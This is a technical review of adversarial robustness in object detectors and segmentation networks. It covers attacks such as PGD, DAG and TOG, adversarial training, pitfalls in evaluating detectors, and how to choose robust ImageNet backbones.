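# Adversarially robust backbones for object detection and semantic segmentation

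## Detectors, segmentation networks and robust ImageNet backbones

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Both tasks are forms of dense prediction because each requires many outputs per image. Most of these networks have a large backbone that extracts features from the image, followed by layers specific to the task. Developers first train the backbone to classify photographs from ImageNet.

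Like image classifiers, detectors and segmentation networks fail on adversarial examples, which are images with small, often invisible changes computed to cause errors. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) points out that such changes can push a detector's average precision close to zero. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. ImageNet classifiers can go through adversarial training too, so a detector or segmentation network can start from a backbone that is already robust. This gives it a large advantage if the whole network then goes through careful adversarial training, but if the rest of the training uses only unmodified images, the finished network has almost no resistance to attacks.

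### From an image to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the detector of the same name, which is used throughout research on robustness. The detector now usually has a ResNet-50 backbone (a 50-layer convolutional network) and a feature pyramid, which Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016) added in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*.

The backbone processes an image in stages, and the last four stages produce feature maps called C2, C3, C4 and C5, with one position for every 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels in each direction. For a photograph of 800 by 1,280 pixels, C2 is a grid of 200 by 320 positions and C5 is a grid of 25 by 40. Each position holds a vector of numbers that describes the surrounding part of the image. The coarser maps carry more information about what the image contains but less about where it is.

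The feature pyramid merges the two kinds of information. It first reduces each vector in C5 to 256 numbers. It then doubles the resolution of this map, adds a similarly reduced C4, and repeats the process with C3 and C2. A final convolution on each resulting map gives the pyramid levels P2 to P5.

A region proposal network then slides over every level and places a few anchors, which are reference boxes of fixed size and shape, at each position. In Lin and colleagues' design, the anchors range from 32 by 32 pixels on P2 to 512 by 512 on an additional coarse level, P6, each in three aspect ratios. The example photograph has about 256,000 anchors. For each anchor, the network predicts a score for "object" against "background" and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor towards the object.

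Many of the resulting boxes cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression reduces this duplication by keeping the box with the highest score, deleting every box that overlaps it too much, and repeating the process with the next highest-scoring box that remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by their combined area, with the shared part counted once. The original detector of Ren and colleagues had a single feature map and about 20,000 anchors for a typical image. An IoU threshold of 0.7 left about 2,000 proposals, and the detector used at most 300 of them at test time.

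The detector takes features for each surviving proposal from a pyramid level that suits the box's size, such as P4 for a box of 224 by 224 pixels and P3 for one of 112 by 112. The head takes a 7 by 7 grid of features from inside the box, passes it through two fully connected layers, and outputs class scores and a refined box. Another round of non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, leaving the final detections. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) note in *LipSSD* that an attacker can target any part of this chain, including the suppression step.

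Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) predicts class scores and box offsets directly for a fixed set of default boxes, or anchors, on several feature maps. RetinaNet, from *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), makes these predictions on a feature pyramid and is trained with a loss that gives less weight to the many easy background examples. FCOS has no anchors and instead predicts, at each feature-map position, the distances to the four sides of the box and a score for how central the position is (*Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection*, 2020). DETR-type detectors use a transformer to output the whole set of objects at once, so they don't need non-maximum suppression.

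### From an image to a class for each pixel

A segmentation network such as UPerNet, introduced in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), can use the same ResNet backbone as a detector, with the same four feature maps, but differs in the layers that follow, called the decoder. UPerNet's decoder first pools C5 over grids of several sizes, so that each position also receives information about the whole scene. It then builds its own feature pyramid, P2 to P5, enlarges the coarser maps to the size of P2, stacks all four and fuses them with a convolution. A classifier computes one score per class at each position. The network then enlarges these score maps to the full image size and assigns each pixel the class with the highest score.

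For the example photograph, this comes to 1,024,000 separate decisions. To ruin the output, an attacker has to change most of them with one perturbation, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one label. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, regard this as a much harder optimization problem, which affects both testing and training.

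### Perturbations, budgets and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image x that raises the network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Without a limit on δ, an attacker could simply paint over the object, so the size of δ, measured by a norm, must stay within a perturbation budget ε.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 8, each red, green and blue value may change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Many papers write this as 8/255 because they rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1.

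The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the total change and the attacker can choose how to distribute it. On the 0 to 1 scale, an ℓ2 budget of 3 is enough to switch nine colour values from fully off to fully on, or to change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by about 2/255 each. Spread evenly over the 800 by 1,280 photograph, the same budget allows less than 0.5/255 per value. An ℓ2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without the image size, unlike an ℓ∞ budget, which puts the same limit on each value at any resolution.

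Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for a harmful δ within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, one step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t), y))\big)$$

Here f is the network with weights θ, y is the correct answer, L is the loss and α is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid colour range. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a value can reach its limit in four steps, and later steps can still move it back.

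Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main evidence that PGD is a strong attack. For each of five images from two small-image datasets, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find much better solutions. This evidence comes from small classifiers and does not settle which loss or step size an attack on a detector or segmentation network should use.

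The same paper frames adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation of each training image while the weights stay fixed. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. Training alternates between the two because a perturbation that worked against the old weights may fail against the new ones. For a detector, L sums a classification loss and a box loss over the objects in the image. For a segmentation network, it sums a classification loss over the pixels.

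Croce and colleagues note that training with a k-step attack takes about k + 1 times as much computation as standard training. PGD finds only an approximate maximum of the loss, so training with it does not prove that the network will resist a stronger attack.

### How a robust backbone is made

Labels for dense prediction take a lot of work to produce, since someone has to draw every box or outline every region. Xiao and colleagues explain that segmentation networks usually start from image classifiers because there are too few training samples. Detectors do too. ImageNet has well over a million training images with one class label each. A backbone trained on them already extracts useful features, so the smaller detection or segmentation dataset is needed mainly to adapt these features and train the new layers, which start from random weights.

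To make a robust backbone, researchers solve the min-max problem above on ImageNet with the ordinary classification loss, then discard the final classification layer and keep the other weights. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained and released several ResNets made this way, with a range of ℓ2 budgets. Other groups have released backbones trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Few detection papers repeat this stage, which takes a lot of compute. *PBCAT* (2025), a method for training detectors against physical patch attacks, takes its backbone from the models of Salman and colleagues and describes a robust backbone as necessary for successful adversarial training of detectors.

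Li and colleagues give two reasons to expect a robust backbone to help a detector. First, an ordinary backbone is easy to attack, so it adds no robustness to the detector. Second, adversarial training needs a lot of data, and detection datasets are small compared with ImageNet.

A robust ImageNet backbone may not make a detector robust. The ImageNet objective protects only the class label, which the classifier computes from the last feature map. A detector with a feature pyramid also uses the earlier maps, and it has to predict boxes. The ImageNet objective doesn't directly require the earlier maps to stay stable under attack, or the detector's new layers to use them stably.

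### Three meanings of "transfer"

Papers on robust backbones often ask whether robustness "transfers", and they do not all mean the same thing.

Salman and colleagues test whether a network that starts from a robust backbone is more accurate on unmodified images of the new task. They report gains, though only small ones for detection. They trained Faster R-CNN detectors in the normal way, starting from robust ResNet-50s, and did not test the detectors under attack. They treat robustness as a property of the starting backbone that may lead to better features.

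Robustness can also mean resistance to natural corruptions such as noise, blur or snow, which involve no attacker and do not depend on the network. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, applied 15 types of synthetic corruption to test images for detection and segmentation. They averaged the network's performance over the 15 types, divided the average by its performance on clean images, and reported how far the result fell below 1. In the experiment for a section headed "Adversarially-trained Networks do not Transfer Robustness to Downstream Tasks", they fine-tuned four of the ℓ2-robust ResNet-50s from Salman and colleagues on clean images, then measured the effect of corruptions but did not test adversarial attacks.

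Li and colleagues use transfer to mean resistance to attacks on the finished detector, and they conclude that robust backbones are essential. This is compatible with Yamada and Otani's result, despite the heading just quoted, because the two studies tested different disturbances and trained their models differently. Li and colleagues trained the whole detector adversarially, while Yamada and Otani fine-tuned in the normal way. For security, what matters is resistance to attacks, which results on clean accuracy or corruptions don't establish.

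### Training routes

The backbone and the later training can each be ordinary or adversarial, which gives a baseline and three routes to compare with it.

| Backbone at the start | Training on the new task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Normal | The usual baseline |
| Robust | Normal | Salman and colleagues; Yamada and Otani |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | "Beni-AT" in Li and colleagues; "AT" in Croce and colleagues |
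| Robust | Adversarial | "Our-AT" in Li and colleagues; "PIR-AT" in Croce and colleagues; *PBCAT* |

The difference between the last two rows best isolates the effect of a robust backbone, provided that the attack, the number of training rounds and the architecture stay the same. Comparing the last row with the baseline mixes this effect with that of the later adversarial training.

In each route, developers can either freeze the backbone and train only the new layers or fine-tune the whole network. Freezing preserves the robust weights. Fine-tuning generally gives better accuracy, but Yamada and Otani warn that it can erase the robustness from the ImageNet stage.

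### Datasets and metrics

Most of the results come from three datasets. PASCAL VOC has 20 object classes, and its usual detection protocol uses 16,551 training images and 4,952 test images. It also has a segmentation version. COCO, the standard benchmark for modern detectors, has 80 classes, and its 2017 edition has 118,287 training images and 5,000 images for testing. ADE20K is a segmentation dataset with 150 classes, 20,210 training images and 2,000 validation images.

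The main metric for detectors is AP50. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box is at least 0.5, but a second detection of the same object counts as an error. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still pass. Evaluators rank the detections of each class by confidence and trace how precision (the share of detections that are correct) changes as recall (the share of true objects found) increases. AP50 is the average precision along this curve, averaged over classes. COCO's own metric, AP, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and gives lower numbers, so AP and AP50 scores can't be compared directly.

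Segmentation papers report mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class s, evaluators count true positive, false positive and false negative pixels over the whole test set and compute

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}$$

The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes. Many papers also report pixel accuracy, the share of pixels assigned the correct class. Large regions such as sky or road dominate pixel accuracy, while mIoU gives rare and common classes equal weight. The two metrics can differ widely even without an attack. In experiments by Croce and colleagues, a normally trained UPerNet reached 93.4% pixel accuracy and 77.2% mIoU on PASCAL VOC.

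## Measuring a detector's robustness

To measure robustness, an evaluator attacks every test image within a fixed budget, runs the detector on the attacked images and computes AP50. The attack is usually white-box, meaning the attacker knows the detector's weights and can compute gradients through it. Since an attack such as PGD may miss the worst perturbation, AP50 under attack is only an upper bound on robustness, and a better attack may lower it. The bound can be very loose. For example, one published defence scored above 40 under a weak attack and below 1 under a stronger one.

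### Attacks built from the detection loss

Li and colleagues write the loss for an image with K objects as the sum of a classification loss and a box regression loss:

$$L_{det} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{cls}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{reg}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)$$

Here ŷ and b̂ are the predicted class scores and box for an object, and y and b are the true class and box. The classification loss is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probability of the correct class falls. The regression loss measures how far the predicted box is from the true one, for example by summing the absolute differences between their coordinates.

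PGD can maximise either loss or both, which gives three attacks that come from earlier work on the training methods MTD and CWAT:

- A_cls maximises the classification loss only.
- A_reg maximises the regression loss only. Some papers call it A_loc.
- A_cwa maximises both losses and multiplies each object's terms by a weight that depends on how many objects of its class are in the image. Without these weights, 20 cars and one bicycle would give the cars 20 of the 21 terms in each sum, and the attack could neglect the bicycle.

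A_reg is usually the weakest of the three attacks. Li and colleagues adversarially trained a Faster R-CNN from an ordinary backbone on PASCAL VOC. It scored 58.5 AP50 on clean images, 40.3 under A_reg, 21.8 under A_cwa and 19.0 under A_cls. A_reg is likely weaker in part because AP50 tolerates fairly large shifts of a box. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) points out another likely reason: class scores also determine which boxes the detector keeps, so an attack on classification damages localization too. A_cwa can be stronger than A_cls, however. An FCOS detector that Li and colleagues adversarially trained on COCO, also from an ordinary backbone, scored 17.7 under A_cls and 16.6 under A_cwa.

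### DAG and TOG

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduces Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack that treats each region proposal as a separate target. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) puts the number of possible proposals at the square of the number of pixels, or about a trillion for an 800 by 1,280 pixel photograph. DAG attacks only the boxes that the region proposal network suggests.

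The attack gives each target t a random wrong label l′ in addition to its correct label l. At every iteration it finds the set T of targets that the detector still classifies correctly, and computes

$$r = \sum_{n \in T} \big( \nabla_x f_{l'_n}(x, t_n) - \nabla_x f_{l_n}(x, t_n) \big)$$

where f is the detector's raw score for a label. A small step along r raises the scores of the wrong labels and lowers those of the correct ones. Targets that the detector already misclassifies drop out of the sum, so the attack concentrates on the rest. The usual limit for detection is 150 iterations, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

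TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradients), a family of attacks by Chow and colleagues, lets the attacker choose the kind of failure. The untargeted version raises the detector's loss, much as PGD does. The vanishing attack lowers the loss for a false answer with no objects, and the mislabeling attack lowers it for one with the true boxes but wrong classes. The fabrication attack raises objectness, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, until the detector reports objects in the background.

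*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini et al., 2026) reports TOG results for YOLOv3, a one-stage detector that scored 78.7 on clean VOC images. The untargeted attack reduced this score to 1.9, the vanishing attack to 17.2 and the fabrication attack to 37.1. The mislabeling attack reduced it to 20.5 when the target was the second most likely class and to 16.4 when it was the least likely. A different implementation of YOLOv3 still scored between 59.5 and 70.2 under these attacks, so images made to fool one set of weights are a poor test of another, even when the architecture is the same.

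Lébé and colleagues ran A_cls, A_reg, DAG and the three targeted TOG attacks on VOC, with an ℓ2 budget of 3. A standard SSD scored between 0.0 and 2.6 under all six. Their own detector, LipSSD, has layers that limit how much a small change in the input can alter the output. Its scores ranged from 16.6 under A_cls to 52.0 under TOG mislabeling. The choice of attack affects the score of a detector with some robustness far more than that of a detector with none.

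Lébé and colleagues also trained an SSD on A_cls and A_reg examples and tested it at a budget of 5. The strongest attack was DAG, which was not used in training. The detector scored 15.1 under DAG and 16.8 under A_cls.

### The collapse of RobustDet

Adversarial training usually costs a detector much of its clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues attributed this to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones, and designed RobustDet to avoid it. Li and colleagues call the same method AARD. It adds a small network, the discriminator, to an SSD. The discriminator judges whether an image is clean or attacked and outputs M weights, π₁ to π_M, which the detector uses to mix M sets of convolution kernels:

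$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i \theta_i$$

Clean and attacked images can pass through different kernels. Because an attacker might fool the discriminator, Dong and colleagues trained it to keep its outputs for the two kinds of image far apart.

An earlier evaluation reported 75.4 AP50 on clean VOC images and 41.5 under A_cls, with 20 PGD steps and ε = 8. Li and colleagues repeated the test with the released code and weights, changing only the step size α. Earlier evaluations had set α equal to ε, while Li and colleagues used ε/4, the most effective of the four sizes they tried (ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε).

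| SSD on PASCAL VOC, ε = 8 | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | A_cwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDet, as Dong and colleagues reported it | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| RobustDet, retested by Li and colleagues | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| No defence | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |

Under the finer attack, RobustDet performed slightly worse than an undefended SSD. Ordinary adversarial training, MTD and CWAT each kept about 20 points under A_cls.

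Suppose that ε = 8 and the attack starts from the unmodified image. With a step size of 8, the first update changes each colour value by −8 or +8. The next update can only leave the value there or return it to its original value, so each value has only three possible settings and the attack jumps between images that are far apart. With a step size of 2, each value has nine possible settings, and the first update changes it by only 2.

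Li and colleagues found that the discriminator worked only when perturbations were large, and that several small updates could easily get past it. They do not trace the failure step by step, but the design suggests how it could happen. After the first small updates, the image is still close to the original, so the discriminator would keep selecting the clean-image kernels, which are easy to attack. The gradient also passes through the discriminator, so the attack can adjust later updates to its response. The final score is close to that of the undefended SSD, which fits this explanation.

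The original evaluation included some sensible checks, but they did not reveal the problem. Dong and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 PGD steps, and RobustDet stayed robust each time. It also scored 52.0 after 150 steps of DAG. But DAG was probably a weak test in that setup, because an SSD trained with CWAT scored 50.3 under DAG and only 22.4 under A_cls. A_cls had reduced the undefended detector to 1.8 in the original tests, but an attack can defeat an ordinary detector and still be too weak to test a defence.

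### A checklist for testing a detector

1. Compute gradients through the whole finished detector, including the backbone, the head and any added module such as a discriminator.
2. Attack the image at the size that the detector processes, and don't resize it afterwards. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an attack designed for transformer detectors, on DETR. The detector's score was 13.2 on the attacked images but 66.6 after they resized the same images to their original dimensions.
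3. Use several losses, including at least one that played no part in training, and give the most weight to the lowest score.
4. Try several step sizes. Steps that are too large make the search coarse, but very small ones may not get far enough. Twenty steps of ε/10 are only just enough to move a value from one end of its range to the other.
5. Increase the number of iterations until AP50 stops falling. Lébé and colleagues used 40 for PGD, 50 for TOG and 100 for DAG. Some images need more than others, as Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) show in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* for attacks that hide pedestrians. Giving more iterations to the images they predicted to be difficult raised the attack's success rate by up to 5.78%.
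6. Test more than one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) cites a warning by Carlini and colleagues that a test at a single ε can mistake a failed attack for robustness. If AP50 stays high even when ε is very large, something is wrong with the attack.
7. Score the final detections, after non-maximum suppression. Xu and colleagues note that when an attack removes one box, an overlapping box that the detector would otherwise have deleted can take its place.
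8. Report clean AP50 alongside the attacked scores. LipSSD's gains on VOC came with a fall in clean AP50 from 78.7 to 56.6, which the scores under attack don't reveal.

The choice of attack budget can change which detector looks better. Lébé and colleagues also built SLipSSD, a less tightly constrained version of LipSSD. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, SLipSSD scored 76.3 under the TOG vanishing attack at an ℓ2 budget of 1, just ahead of LipSSD at 75.9. At a budget of 3, SLipSSD fell to 43.2, while LipSSD fell only to 64.9.

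### Which results are comparable

Scores at different values of ε are not comparable, even within one paper. Li and colleagues, for example, use ε = 8 on VOC and ε = 4 on COCO. Winter and colleagues found that papers also define ε differently, so equal values can be misleading too. In the EBAD attack, ε limits the total change to each colour value, but in CAA it limits only the change per step. A third attack, OSFD, changed values by up to 7 with ε set to 5.

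Input resolution also matters, especially for ℓ2 budgets. Lébé and colleagues tested VOC images at 300 by 300 pixels with a budget of 3, and KITTI images at 1,024 by 1,024 with a budget of 1. Spread evenly, these budgets allow changes of about 1.5/255 and 0.14/255 per colour value. LipSSD's scores under A_cls, 65.3 on KITTI and 16.6 on VOC, do not show that it was more robust on KITTI, because the budget per value was about ten times smaller there and the datasets differ.

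A comparison of two defences also needs to use the same detector. Li and colleagues ran SSD at 300 by 300 pixels and Faster R-CNN at 1,000 by 600, so a gap between their scores for the two could come from the architecture or the resolution. For the undefended SSD, Dong and colleagues report a clean AP50 of 77.5 and Li and colleagues report 76.2, so a difference of a point or two between papers is little evidence that one defence is better.

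The definition of AP can change a detector's score substantially. Li and colleagues' normally trained Faster R-CNN scored 62.2 AP50 on clean COCO images but 40.5 on COCO's stricter AP. Some papers use "mAP" to mean AP50, and others use it to mean COCO's AP. Attack success rates are also hard to compare because each paper defines success differently.

It also matters whether the attacker had access to the defended detector. Winter and colleagues raised YOLOv3's score under OSFD from 6.6 to 69.1 by training it on OSFD images, but they appear to have tested it on images prepared earlier rather than recomputing the attack against the new weights. One sign of this is that further training on clean images alone raised the score under EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this gain to training data that better matched the test set, but it could also mean that the old perturbations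 were less effective against the changed weights. Either way, 69.1 is not comparable with the scores of about 20 that Li and colleagues measured by attacking each adversarially trained detector directly.

### No standard attack for detectors

The usual test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if it withstands all four.

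Li and colleagues did not use AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks are specific to classification. AutoAttack's way of combining attacks also doesn't carry over directly, because AP50 ranks detections from the whole test set together and doesn't simply label each image "robust" or "not robust". Papers on detectors usually report a separate score for each attack.

Recent benchmarks have not filled this gap. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 61 detectors and uses each one's lowest score under two 20-iteration attacks, PGD and BIM. But BIM is essentially PGD without a random start, and the benchmark leaves out attacks designed for detectors. Its stated aim is to compare detectors, not to establish how robust each one is.

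In February 2026, Winter and colleagues still described the field as lacking any standardized evaluation. Their benchmark adds two useful measures. One is average precision with all classes merged, which shows whether the detector still finds objects. The other is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. But they chose attacks largely for how well they transfer between detectors, and left out TOG because it transfers poorly. This makes the benchmark less suitable for judging a defence against an attacker who knows the detector's weights.

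*PADetBench* (2024) simulates 23 physical attacks, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences against adversarial patches. Neither benchmark tests small changes spread over the whole image.

Certified methods give a lower bound on robustness by proving that no perturbation within a given budget can change the output beyond a stated limit. The main example for detectors is median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of the predictions. Lébé and colleagues note that its inventors used 2,000 runs for a single smoothed detection. According to Li and colleagues, certified methods for detectors so far work only for very small perturbations.

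## Choosing a robust backbone

Most developers will start from a published robust backbone, since adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues raised an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN's AP50 under attack from 25.5 to 32.4 just by changing the backbone. The main things to check in a backbone are its architecture, its feature map resolutions, its ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack, and the norm and perturbation budget used in training.

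### Where to find one

Research on robust detectors often uses the ResNets of Salman and colleagues. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal released several transformers with *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), along with a ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network of a newer design than ResNet. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a wider range of architectures, including much larger ones, for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). Their code platform, thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, provides trained checkpoints and can attack object detectors. The weights from Li and colleagues' detection experiments are on Hugging Face.

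RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and links to many of their checkpoints. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 30 models in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, which uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4. On average, these models classified 73.1% of clean images and 46.7% of attacked images correctly. Their clean accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the same architectures trained normally.

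The ranking has fewer independent options than entries. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the top 24 entries as of February 2025. Seven were Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, smaller versions of these two models, or models built on their weights.

### Architecture and feature maps

ResNet, ConvNeXt and the transformer Swin all process an image in four stages, which produce features at the several resolutions a feature pyramid needs. A plain vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches, usually 16 pixels wide, and keeps the same grid throughout. For an 800 by 1,280 photograph, every layer has 50 by 80 positions. XCiT, a ViT variant whose attention takes less compute, also keeps a single grid. To use either with a feature pyramid, a developer has to add layers that create the other resolutions, and these layers have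 had no robust pretraining.

Liu et al. tested the following backbones on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4. They trained all of them except the ResNet-50, which comes from Salman et al., and the XCiT-L, which comes from Debenedetti et al.

| Backbone | Parameters (millions) | Resolutions | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | Four | 65.5 | 36.9 |
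| ViT-B | 83 | One | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| XCiT-L | 104 | One | 75.8 | 49.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 | Four | 77.3 | 54.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | Four | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Swin-B | 84 | Four | 76.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | Four | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 187 | Four | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The most robust backbones here, ConvNeXt and Swin, also suit a feature pyramid. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B are about the same size as ViT-B but score at least 7 points higher under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt comes close to Swin at every size, so a robust backbone does not have to be a transformer. Liu and colleagues attribute this robustness to features the modern designs share, such as cutting the input into patches, larger convolution kernels, and fewer activation and normalization layers.

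However, one of these features, the patch-cutting first layer, may not help. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced this layer in ConvNeXt and ViT with a short series of ordinary convolutions. This improved robustness, especially against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. Their modified ConvNeXt-T reached 50.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with only 28.6 million parameters. Detector code written for the standard ConvNeXt needs the same change before it can load these weights.

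### Robust accuracy, norm and budget

A backbone's robust accuracy is only informative if the attack was strong. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, two ResNet-152s score 48.8% and 49.6% under PGD with 100 steps, but 41.0% and 46.7% under AutoAttack. Similarly, when Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-L on single-step attacks, it scored slightly higher than the smaller XCiT-M under 10-step PGD but lower under AutoAttack (43.8% versus 45.2%). Training XCiT-L on two-step attacks raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.6%.

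Small differences between sources mean little because the sources use different test images. For XCiT-S, Liu and colleagues measured 43.1% on their 1,000 images, while Debenedetti and colleagues report 41.8% on the 5,000 that RobustBench uses.

The two ResNet-152s also had different training budgets. The one trained with a budget of 4 scored higher at a test budget of 4, but the one trained with 16 scored higher at a test budget of 8. A developer should therefore look for a backbone whose training budget is close to the one the detector will face. ImageNet models are usually trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4, which Li and colleagues also used on COCO.

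The norm needs checking too, since the same group may publish both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ models. Salman and colleagues released an ℓ2 ResNet-50 as well as the ℓ∞ one in the table. The ℓ2 model scores 34.8% under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 3, which is close to the ℓ∞ model's 36.9%, but the two figures measure resistance to different attacks.

### How the backbone was trained

Backbones with the same architecture can differ greatly in robustness because of how they were trained. Debenedetti and colleagues first trained ConvNeXt-T with the heavy data augmentation (distorting, blending and partly erasing images) standard in normal training. Training collapsed, and accuracy was 0.08%. The same network reached 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack when they used only basic cropping, flipping and colour changes, increased weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and raised the perturbation budget over the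 first ten epochs. The same changes raised XCiT-S from 28.7% to 41.8%.

Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for Swin-S. Randomly transforming training images and blending pairs of them raised its robust accuracy from 48.7% to 54.9%, while stronger weight decay lowered it. Training length may be one reason for the difference. Liu and colleagues trained their large ConvNeXt and Swin models for 300 epochs, three times as long as Debenedetti and colleagues trained theirs, and heavy augmentation helps prevent the overfitting that long training can cause. The architectures also differ, so neither result gives a general rule. A published backbone's AutoAttack score is a safer guide to its robustness than its training recipe.

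A well-known pretrained model is not necessarily a good starting point for adversarial training. When Liu and colleagues started ViT-B from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, its final robust accuracy was 42.8% instead of 49.7%. Starting Swin-B from normal training on ImageNet-21K, a much larger set of labelled images, sped up adversarial training but barely changed the final robust accuracy (57.4% instead of 57.3%).

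### From ImageNet robustness to detector robustness

The best evidence that a more robust backbone gives a more robust detector comes from Li and colleagues. They trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR (a DETR-type detector) on COCO, each with three backbones: the ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues, the ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues, and a ConvNeXt-T made with the recipe of Liu and colleagues. They used the same kind of adversarial training every time, starting from the robust backbone and training the whole detector.

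Each cell below gives AP50 on clean images, AP50 under A_cls with ε = 4, and the second value as a share of the first.

| Backbone and its ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 36.4% | 49.3, 25.5 (52%) | 46.6, 25.2 (54%) | 49.1, 27.7 (56%) |
| ConvNeXt-T, 44.4% | 52.9, 29.8 (56%) | 51.4, 29.5 (57%) | 51.6, 28.9 (56%) |
| ConvNeXt-T, 48.8% | 55.4, 32.4 (58%) | 53.8, 31.7 (59%) | 52.0, 32.0 (62%) |

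Every step to a more robust backbone raised both clean AP50 and AP50 under attack for all three detectors, so some of the gain under attack could reflect better detection in general. The share of AP50 retained under attack helps separate this effect from better resistance to the attack. For Faster R-CNN, that share rose from 52% with ResNet-50 to 58% with the better ConvNeXt-T. Had it stayed at 52%, the higher clean score alone would have raised AP50 under attack from 25.5 to about 28.7. The detector scored 32.4, so better resistance accounts for a little over half of the gain.

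ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T also differ in architecture. ConvNeXt-T is stronger even after normal training, so its more robust weights may not explain the whole improvement. Only the comparison between the two ConvNeXt-Ts holds the architecture fixed. The one with 4.4 points higher robust ImageNet accuracy scored higher under A_cls by 2.6 points with Faster R-CNN, 2.2 with FCOS and 3.1 with DN-DETR. Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate robustness, because a different training recipe can improve the features in other ways.

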